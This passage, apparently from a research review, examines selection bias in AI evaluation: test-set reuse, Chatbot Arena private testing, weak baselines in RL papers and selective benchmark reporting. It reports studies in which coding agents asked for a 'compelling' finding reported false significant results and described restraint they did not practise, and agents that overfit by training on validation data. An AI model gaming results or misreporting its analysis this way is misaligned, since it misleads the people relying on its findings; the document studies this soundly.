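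REUSE saved some of this budget by improving drafts on the development set and submitting only promising ones for the final test. In a follow-up with ten seeds, it used the test set only about four times per run. The other methods did not build up drafts this way, so the table compares drafting as well as promotion rules. Without drafts, REUSE still made no false promotions, but it averaged only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000.

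Even with drafts, REUSE promoted 3.2 candidates per run at 2,000 items, compared with 13.0 for the simplest method. It achieved almost the same final gain because its steps were larger, but that may not hold for other tasks. Under the simplest method, 22 of the 30 runs at 2,000 items ended with a gain between 7.0 and 7.4 points, which suggests they had reached a plateau. Where progress consists of many small improvements, a strict test could reject most of them.

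### What a lucky incumbent does to the next comparison

A false promotion also affects later comparisons, and the direction of the effect depends on the data. Suppose the old version has a true accuracy of 80% and scores 80% on the test set. A new version with a true accuracy of 79% scores 82% by chance and replaces it. The next candidate has a true accuracy of 80% and scores 80%.

On the same test items, this candidate appears 2 points worse than the incumbent, although it is really 1 point better. Luck raised the incumbent's score, so the baseline is too high and the loop may reject real improvements. A developer's choice of a low baseline has the opposite effect. The bias against the candidate is smaller if the same luck also raises its score, which is likely when it differs from the incumbent in only one or two settings.

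On fresh items, the incumbent's luck disappears on average, and the candidate correctly appears 1 point better. But the candidate is no better than the version that the loop discarded, so a developer who counted this gain as further progress would be counting the reversal of an earlier loss. Comparing the final version with the starting one on fresh data avoids this problem.

Measuring the total gain on the reused items overstates it. For the simplest method, Sun and colleagues found an average overstatement of 0.43 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 with 10,000. For REUSE, the overstatement was 0.05 and 0.06 points, indistinguishable from zero. Even 0.43 points is only about 6% of the true gain of 7.04 points, so the loop made real progress despite its many false steps.

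### Reuse by more capable agents

A study with a stronger model also found little overstatement. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modeling. The agents ran up to several hundred experiments per task and saw a score on the same validation set each time. The models' scores on that set stayed close to their scores on data the agents never saw.

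Bertran and colleagues propose that good strategies are simple enough to describe briefly, which leaves little room to encode quirks of the validation data. To test this, they had a model summarize each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation set. The new agent matched the original, within a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases. In another experiment, they told the agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, and the agents did just as well. This suggests that withholding exact scores, as REUSE does, need not slow the search much.

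The agents could overfit when conditions encouraged it. Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples, told them to maximize the score at all costs, and for several tasks made the validation set smaller or its labels noisier. In 38 of the 102 versions the researchers examined, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Often the agents had trained on the validation examples.

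These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. Bertran and colleagues compared overall scores on seen and unseen data, mostly with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and did not check whether each small step was a real improvement. The total gain a developer reports from such a search may be nearly right, but there is much weaker evidence that the latest step improved on the previous version.

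### Do current agents select favorable results?

Luo and colleagues tested systems that used models now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Newer evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. One fault was that the agents presented negative results from small samples as substantive findings, which is almost the opposite of hiding failures. But two projects are too few to show how agents usually behave.

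Kirgis and colleagues also point out that people can select among the papers an AI system writes. A developer can submit many papers to conferences and announce only those accepted. The developers of The AI Scientist v2 did disclose the number of attempts in one such test, where one of three papers scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold.

Agents have shown much stronger selection when choosing a statistical analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, compared with the 5% expected from a single analysis fixed in advance.

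The simulated trials had nine outcomes, each measured twice. Testing all 18 and reporting the best would give a significant result about 60% of the time if the tests were independent, and less often if they were positively correlated. Choosing among outcomes could therefore produce a rate close to Claude's, while GPT-6.1-Sol probably searched further, for example through subgroups or different statistical models. The request for something compelling invited this kind of searching, so the rates may be lower under a neutral instruction.

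Gunsilius and colleagues also developed a way to measure the selection. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They do this separately for subsamples where that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original one and for the rest. If $p$ is the reported p-value, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the rates of choosing the same analysis in the favorable and unfavorable subsamples, the corrected p-value is

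$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}.$$

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and chooses the same analysis in 60% of favorable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the two rates were equal, the correction would not change the p-value. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

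The agents' descriptions of what they were doing did not reliably match their behavior. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis on data from a well-known minimum wage study, even though the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling result.

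Gunsilius and colleagues studied the choice of analyses rather than baselines, but their method resembles Luo and colleagues' reversed-score experiment. Both change the results an agent sees and check whether its choice changes with them. In principle, a developer whose agent picks the baseline could do the same by rerunning the candidate baselines, showing the agent the new scores and recording how often it picks the one that happens to score lowest.

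## Private testing on Chatbot Arena and the dispute over its size

On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, some companies have privately tested many versions of a new model before publishing the score of one. This lets them select a high score for the new model rather than a low one for the baseline. As calculated earlier, the highest of $N$ equally good versions scores $c(N)s$ too high on average. In April 2025, critics estimated that private testing could raise a score by 100 points, while the leaderboard's operators put the figure at about 11. Most of the gap arises because the two sides counted different things.

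### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities. Its operators later renamed themselves LMArena and now go by Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads the replies of two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote and doesn't count votes cast after that.

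A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_j-\beta_i}}.$$

The software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. It can compare two models that users never voted on head to head, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. A model's published score is $1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\beta$, where $\beta$ is its estimated strength, so a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds that users prefer the higher-scoring model. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead to 52.4%.

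The score is noisy because it comes from a limited number of votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, calculate that $n$ votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Arena's official ranks take the scores' confidence intervals into account, so a small lead in points may not mean a better rank.

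The policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 allowed private testing. A company could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, and the operators would collect votes until the score settled or the company withdrew the model. They would share the result only with the company.

### Twenty-seven versions from one company

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They contacted the leaderboard's operators in November 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in unusually few battles. During those discussions, they learned that some companies were testing several versions in private.

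"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted private models using 5,864 battles collected between January and March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had made them. This did not affect the scores, because the site discards votes when a model reveals its identity. The paper attributed 27 private models to Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

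These counts are approximate. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and responses from several of the leaderboard operators' own experimental models identified them as ChatGPT. For one of the models attributed to Meta, only one response identified its maker. The researchers could also have missed some models, because they saw only a sample of battles over three months.

The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company (Meta) tested 27 versions and then released one model, which ranked second. Meta therefore had many versions to choose from. But Singh and colleagues did not have the private models' scores, so the data do not show whether Meta released the highest-scoring version or how far apart the scores were.

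The paper also offers circumstantial evidence. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model retook the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that one company could retake the lead within a week unless it was already testing several versions. That seems reasonable, but parallel testing would produce the same pattern whether the later version was better or just scored higher by chance.

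### How many points is selection worth?

The revised paper gives two estimates that are hard to reconcile. According to its summary of findings, testing 10 versions raises the expected highest score by about 100 points, but according to the main text and appendix, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Testing more versions can't lower the expected highest score, so the 100 is probably left over from the first edition, and 50 points for 20 versions is the estimate to use.

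LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, had objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation did not model the leaderboard at all. The simulation drew scores from a normal distribution centered on 1200 and plotted the highest, so the result depended entirely on a variance that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A larger variance would have produced a larger gain.

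The revised simulation addresses part of this objection by generating individual battles and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them, but the researchers still had to choose how much the versions truly differ. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above average, the observed scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is more than four times the noise left after 3,000 votes, so nearly all of it must come from real differences between the versions. Only the companies and the operators have the private scores that would show whether a spread that large is realistic.

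If the versions are identical, there is no such choice to make, because the only variation is noise in the votes. For this case, the paper's appendix uses the approximation

$$\text{average inflation}\approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

which gives 17.7 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The approximation runs somewhat high. The exact average for normally distributed noise, $c(50)$ times 6.3, is 14.3 points. The operators ran their own simulation, which started from real Arena data, and found about 11 points for the same case. The formula ignores ties, which make results less variable, and this might explain part of the remaining difference. So when the two sides calculate the same thing, they differ by only a few points.

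The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also argues from a scaling law that divides the logarithm of the number of versions $M$ by the number of votes $n$. The appendix's formula confirms the general argument, with the inflation proportional to the square root of the whole fraction, $\sqrt{\ln M/n}$. Quadrupling the votes therefore halves the inflation, and going from 10 versions to 50 raises it by about 30%.

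The note makes the important assumption that each model has at least 3,000 votes, but LMArena says it used to publish the scores of privately tested models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The 2026 policy sets the minimum at 1,000. The table gives the average inflation, in points, from publishing the highest score among several identical versions.

| Identical versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
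|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 27 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 24.7 | 14.3 | 7.8 |

Even the largest of these figures is far below 100. A score that is 14 points too high would make an average model appear to win about 52% of its battles against equally good ones. But leaderboard scores are often close together, so an error of this size can change the order of several models.

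### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the leaderboard itself by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052, with a confidence interval extending 21 or 22 points on each side. The other scored 1069, with an interval extending 19 to 23 points. Four other models scored between them.

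LMArena replied that the intervals overlap, so the difference is noise and gives no evidence that the copies would rank differently. It also complained that the paper had left out the intervals, although the operators had supplied them. The revised paper includes them.

The operators are right about the noise. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that entered two identical copies and published only the higher score would still gain about 6 points on average. Under the paper's formula, a standard error of 11 points corresponds to about 1,000 votes, well short of the 3,000 in the operators' calculation.

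In a second test, the researchers entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been candidates for the final release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The intervals extended 25 to 29 points on either side of the first score and 18 to 23 on either side of the second, so these overlap too. Scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, and this 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. That is moderate evidence that the first version really was better on Arena, though part of the gap is probably still luck.

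Singh and colleagues tested only two versions each time to avoid taking up more of the voters' time. The experiment confirms that scores vary enough for selection to matter, but it can't show how much a company gains from testing 27 versions.

### How quickly fresh votes remove the luck

The operators' best argument is that the leaderboard keeps collecting users' votes after a model's release. The company did not use these votes to choose the model, so they serve as a fresh test of it. LMArena concludes that selection bias "quickly goes to zero".

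How quickly the inflation shrinks depends on whether Arena keeps the test votes. If Arena pools them with the new votes, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the test votes' share of the total, as it does when a hybrid trial pools selected historical controls with concurrent ones. With 50 identical versions and 3,000 test votes each, the initial inflation of 14.3 points falls to 8.6 after 2,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000. If Arena dropped the test votes, the inflation would disappear immediately, but the score would be noisier until enough new votes arrived.

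Popular new models can collect votes quickly. On one day in February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled. New votes may therefore soon correct the bias in a leading model's score, but a company that announces the score on launch day gets the publicity before that happens.

Fresh votes also limit memorization. In a post introducing the site, LMArena says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so no model can prepare for them, however many versions a company tests. But a version can still get a lucky score if it happens to face easier opponents or more sympathetic voters during its test.

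### A better version or a luckier one

In an example from the paper's appendix, a company tests 50 versions whose true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version receives 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that the highest score will be about 56 points above the average version's true score, but the exact average gap is about 47 points.

By the earlier split between noise and real differences, about 43 of those 47 points are real. The company has found a version that Arena's users prefer, and luck inflates its published score by only about 4 points, compared with 14 when the versions were identical.

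Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias and point out that some of it would remain even with unlimited votes. The operators count only the part due to luck as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the original simulation confuses the two, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The arithmetic supports both sides because the critics compare the published score with that of an average version, while the operators compare it with the true score of the version the company chose.

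The appropriate comparison depends on the claim. If a reader wants to know which of two released models Arena's users prefer, the number of other versions the companies discarded matters only for the few points that luck adds to a score. The operators' answer is right for this question, because a company that chooses its best version by any sound method has a better product to release.

A reader may instead take the leaderboard as evidence of which company trains better models. In another of the paper's simulations, one company's family of models is slightly weaker on average than its rival's. That company tests several versions and publishes the best, while the rival submits only one, and the weaker family ranks higher. The published version may be better than the rival's single entry, but the ranking is still misleading about which family is better on average, and fresh votes won't correct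 that.

This is why access to private testing matters to the critics. LMArena denies favoring large companies. It says any company can submit as many versions as the system has capacity for, and Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models from January 2025 onward, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test multiple versions, so a company reading the earlier rules might not have realized that it could. Even with equal access, the comparison would be unequal if one company could afford to train 27 candidates and another only one.

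It is also unclear what a higher Arena score measures. Private tests give companies users' prompts as well as scores, and Singh and colleagues found that running three versions instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on data mixtures containing from zero to 70% Arena data. As the Arena share rose, the model's win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

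LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by another AI model, so it can't show what would happen with human voters. This objection fairly limits what the experiment can show about the size of the effect. The experiment also tested training on Arena data rather than choosing among finished versions. Still, the result suggests that a model can improve at what Arena rewards without improving elsewhere. If a company chooses a version by Arena votes, even a real gain of 43 points may be confined to the kinds of prompts and replies that Arena's users like.

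### When the released model is a different one

The operators' defense depends on the company releasing the model that users voted on. Meta did not do this with Llama 4 Maverick, whose Arena score in April 2025 came from a different version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The operators said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) on his blog, that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer.

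The operators said Meta's reading of the policy did not match what they expected of companies. They published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. They also announced changes to their rules and arranged to test the version Meta had released for download.

Neither side's formula covers this case. The experimental version's score may have been accurate, and more votes would only have made it more precise. The mistake was attributing that score to a different model. An AI developer who re-runs a selected system to remove the effect of luck therefore also needs to check that the claim is about that same system.

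### The rules in 2026

In their 2025 reply, the operators promised to label a released model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. If 3,000 test votes still counted when the label came off, about 60% of the original inflation would remain, as calculated above.

The operators revised LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* in mid-2025 to state explicitly that companies may test multiple versions of a model. They added the promised label, "preliminary", on September 18, 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label applies to any model that a company tests anonymously and then releases, even if there was only one version, so it covers more models than the operators had promised. But the rule for removing it is vaguer, because a score stays preliminary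 until the model has received "enough fresh votes", with no number given.

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps private testing largely as it was. Companies can test multiple versions, subject to the system's capacity, and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares the results only with the company. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, however, the test can't be stopped, and Arena publishes the score.

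The policy also addresses the Maverick problem. Arena can publish a score up to two weeks before a model's general release, but only if the company confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it retests the model. All these rules remain in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer policy that also covers tests of AI agents.

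Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every tested version's score permanently and to limit the number of versions, suggesting a maximum of three at a time for each company. Neither 2026 policy does this, and neither requires a company to disclose how many versions it tested. Readers can see from the label that a private test took place, but not how much luck raised the score.

The policies also don't say that Arena will discard the test votes once fresh ones have arrived. Arena has sometimes restricted a score to newer votes. In July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, though the changelog gives no reason. Scoring every privately tested model only on votes cast from its release date onward would remove the luck without requiring anyone to reveal how many versions they had tried.

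## Audits of published baselines and model release reports

An auditor can re-run a published baseline and find that its score was too low, or list the rivals and benchmarks that a paper left out. Neither finding shows whether the researchers had seen the scores when they made their choices. Looking at many papers together doesn't settle this either, because most mistakes in testing a baseline, including the prompt and length-limit errors described earlier, lower its score. Baselines would therefore tend to be too low even without selection.

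Readers also select among results. Suppose 100 teams test methods that have no effect, and each runs its baseline only once. The teams whose baselines happen to score low will report the largest gains, and their papers will probably attract the most attention. An auditor who examines the best-known papers will find many low baselines, although no team had a second run to choose from.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

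*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) reviews seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In this method, a model attempts problems and receives rewards, normally for correct answers. Some of the papers reported large gains even with random rewards, with rewards for the model's own confidence, or with a single training problem. The baseline was the same model before training.

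Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's starting score with scores for the same model from its developer or from Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose team included Prabhu. They ran no new tests. They concluded that the papers had significantly underreported the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when properly tested. The reviewers suspected that the low starting scores came from unsuitable randomness settings, prompts without worked examples, and software that failed to recognize correct answers.

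The table shows approximate MATH500 scores from two of the seven papers. The first three rows come from *Spurious Rewards*, which trained a seven-billion-parameter model, and the last comes from a paper that trained a smaller model on a single problem. The re-measured starting scores come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| What the training rewarded | Starting score in the paper | Score after training | Reported gain | Re-measured starting score | Gain over that score |
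|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer format only | 49 | 65 | 16 | 64 | 1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 49 | 70 | 21 | 64 | 6 |
| Correct answers | 49 | 78 | 29 | 64 | 14 |
| Correct answers to one problem | 36 | 74 | 38 | 52 | 22 |

The higher starting scores remove nearly all of the gain from rewarding format, but less than half of the gain from training on one problem.

Random variation between runs can't explain the starting score of 49. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same untrained model three times, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The score of 49 is 15 points below theirs, too large a gap to get by repeating the test and keeping the lowest run, so the two set-ups must have differed in a way that affected the score. A team could get such a low score by trying several set-ups and keeping the one least favorable to the baseline, but also by using a single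 poorly chosen prompt.

### Running both models again

The last column of the table takes the starting score from one set-up and the final score from another, which is a weakness. A reader of the review objected that a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, in which case the reported gain would be correct. Testing this would require running both models in the same set-up.

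The reviewers agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also cited two other papers in which the same untrained model scored 63.6% and 64.8%. They accepted that their review showed the papers' evidence was insufficient but did not show that the papers were wrong.

A better set-up may help the untrained model more, because training can teach a model to write its answer where the test software looks for it. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), an untrained model states in a sentence that the correct answer is B, while its trained successor puts the B in a box, as mathematical test software often requires. Both answers are right, but software that checks only for a box would give credit only to the trained model. Software that recognized both forms measured a gain of 9.8 points, so the change of format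 may not explain the whole improvement.

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team confirmed how much the prompt matters. Telling the untrained seven-billion-parameter model to solve the problem using Python raised its score by 15.0 points. Meaningless filler text raised it by 19.4 points over the developer's default prompt, almost as much as the 21.4 points the team had reported for training with random rewards. The team said its findings held across several prompts, and the version of the paper presented at ICML 2026 still reports the 21.4-point gain.

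The two sides disagree less than this suggests. *Spurious Rewards* argues that training with random rewards can amplify behavior the model learned earlier, which is compatible with finding that a prompt can bring out the same behavior. A low starting score is a more serious problem for a claim that training taught a model to reason better, because the trained model must then beat the untrained one under a good prompt. But a researcher who tries many prompts on the test questions and keeps the best will make the baseline somewhat too high.

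### Gains that survive a shared set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran both trained and untrained models in the same set-up, for a different group of papers. They averaged ten runs on each of two 30-question mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and three runs on MATH500. The table gives each trained model's percentage-point gain over its starting model.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
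|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 1.0 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |

Reinforcement learning clearly raised the MATH500 scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that *Spurious Rewards* started from, so some such gains remain under a better set-up. Among the methods that started from R1-Distill, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, only DeepScaleR produced a significant improvement.

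Single runs of the short tests are very noisy. Across 20 runs of each of nine models, the random seed alone changed scores by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points. R1-Distill's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a developer who used the lowest of eight runs as the baseline would create an average false gain of about 6.8 points, compared with DeepScaleR's real gain of 8.3 points.

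LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. But the 2025 test was also harder for these models (the untrained model scored only 8.7%), so a real improvement might not have shown up there.

Using a different earlier version as the baseline could reverse some of the conclusions. The developer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also released a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9% on MATH500. Oat-Zero, at 79.4%, scores 15.1 points higher than the base version but 3.5 points lower than the instruction-trained one. SimpleRL-Zoo and LIMR also score between the two versions. Researchers have a good reason to compare with the base version, since it shows what their training added, but a reader choosing a model needs the comparison with the instruction-trained version.

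### Reported and standardized scores

The new model's score can also be too high. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-tested seven trained models under standard conditions, averaging 32 runs, and made 14 comparisons with published scores. The published score was higher in eight cases, by up to 15.8 points, and lower in six, by up to 6.4. The average difference was 2.2 points, or 1.1 without the largest.

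The errors are less balanced on AIME 2024, a test often used to announce progress. Six of the seven published scores were higher than the re-measured ones, and the average difference was 5.2 points. On the other tests, only two of seven were higher, and the published scores were 0.8 points lower on average. This pattern would appear if developers reported their best runs on the most prominent test. However, seven scores is a small sample, and five of the seven comparisons on other tests come from a single model. Tu and colleagues also warn that some published scores used different sampling settings or ways of combining answers, so the differences don't measure selection alone.

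Open-RS3 has the largest difference. Its published score on AIME 2024 was 46.7%, but Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an average of 29.7% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The published score is 3.7 standard deviations above that average. Even the best of a thousand runs would, on average, be only 3.2 standard deviations above it, so the published test probably differed in more than its random seed.

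Tu and colleagues describe another way to make a baseline weak, by giving the new model more attempts. Some evaluations count a question as solved if any of several answers is correct. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question would score 30% with one attempt but 83% with five independent attempts. If a developer gives the new model five attempts and the old model one, most of the apparent gain may come from the extra attempts.

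They also question what a gain on MATH500 means. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it still gave the correct final answer 58% of the time, which suggests that it had seen many of the problems in training. It never did so on AIME 2025, though that is probably partly because the questions are harder. Still, if a model has memorized answers, a prompt or a little training that helps it recall them could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

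### Counting wins across papers

*Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, the June 2026 study of methods for choosing input variables, looked for signs of bias in 28 papers published between 1994 and 2025. For each paper, it calculated a win rate, the percentage of datasets on which the new method beat every baseline. The average was 78%, and ten papers reported wins on every dataset.

Win rates were lower in papers with more datasets or more baselines. The twelve papers with two to six datasets averaged a win rate of 87%, compared with 70% for the eight with ten or more. Together, the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods explained 33% of the variation in win rates.

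Adding baselines lowers the win rate even without selection, because a win requires beating all of them. A new method that is exactly as good as its rivals has a 50% chance of beating one rival, but only about an 11% chance of beating all of eight. Adding datasets does not automatically lower the average win rate, so the lower rates in papers with more datasets are more suggestive of selection. But older papers used fewer datasets and may have compared against weaker baselines, and the regression did not adjust for the year. The average win rate fell from 100% before 2010 to 69% in the 2020s, while the average number of datasets rose from 3.4 to 11.

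The study found clearer evidence of incomplete comparisons. Six papers reported results for only some of the datasets they had mentioned. Only six of the 28 papers compared their method with the simplest alternative, which is to use all the available variables. In those six, the new methods beat the competing methods chosen for comparison on 85% of datasets on average, but beat the full set of variables on only 74%. Leaving out this simple baseline may have made the new methods in the other 22 papers look better.

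Weak baselines have also been found in other areas of machine learning. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products and films. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed claims that machine learning solves the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of 76 papers that claimed an advantage, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline, for example by choosing a slow numerical method or comparing solutions of different accuracy. They also found signs that researchers withheld unfavorable results. Neither study shows how often researchers chose a weak baseline because of its score.

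### Do laboratories report their best benchmarks?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether large AI developers publish scores selectively by comparing the benchmarks they report with those they don't. If developers favor benchmarks that flatter their models, the models should look more capable on the reported ones.

Average scores wouldn't provide a fair comparison, because some benchmarks are harder than others. The test instead uses a statistical model in which a score depends on both the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

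$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onward, they estimated each model's capability once from nine reported benchmarks and once from ten unreported ones. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they needed one benchmark in both groups, so they repeated the calculation with each benchmark as the shared one.

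Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year at the time, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. The researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks into random groups to see how often chance produced a difference this large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

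The test could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter. A difference would have needed to reach roughly 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant, according to a normal approximation based on the average p-value. The ten most capable models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so selective reporting could have changed their order without the test detecting it.

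The definition of a reported benchmark also hides selection from one release to the next. If a laboratory publishes a score for one model and drops the benchmark for the next because the score was disappointing, the benchmark still counts as reported for both. It also counts as reported for the models of laboratories that never mentioned it. The scores come from the research organization Epoch AI's own tests and from other outside sources, so the analysis might miss a flattering set-up in a laboratory's own tests. The analysis also doesn't cover which older models or rivals a laboratory chose for comparison.

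The same paper shows why the choice of benchmarks could matter even if luck did not affect the scores. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than expected from their overall capability, but lower than expected on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where images were taken. Several of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Each company could make its models look stronger by favoring the benchmarks on which they do relatively well.

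OpenThinker2, a freely available reasoning model, scored 22.5 points higher than its predecessor on AIME 2024. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it did worse on benchmarks that its announcement did not cover, scoring 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench, another mathematics test. They suspect that the choice of training data had fitted the new version to the announced benchmarks. The results don't show whether its developers had run the other tests before leaving them out.

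### What safety reports leave out

Developers also compare models in their safety reports, where a small gain may suit them better than a large one if they want to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a detailed checklist to assess how companies reported tests of knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They assessed the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

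None of the reports fully described how the company had prompted and run its models. Readers need those details to tell whether an older model had the same instructions, tools and number of attempts as the new one. None gave an example question from its tests or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusions. A company that doesn't specify this can decide which comparison matters after seeing the scores.

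The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a gain. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. The test's developer, SecureBio, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached a ceiling and so failed to distinguish the two models.

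The timing gives no reason to think that OpenAI hid a gain this way on purpose, though a company could. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also clearly explained in that report that it had changed another test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

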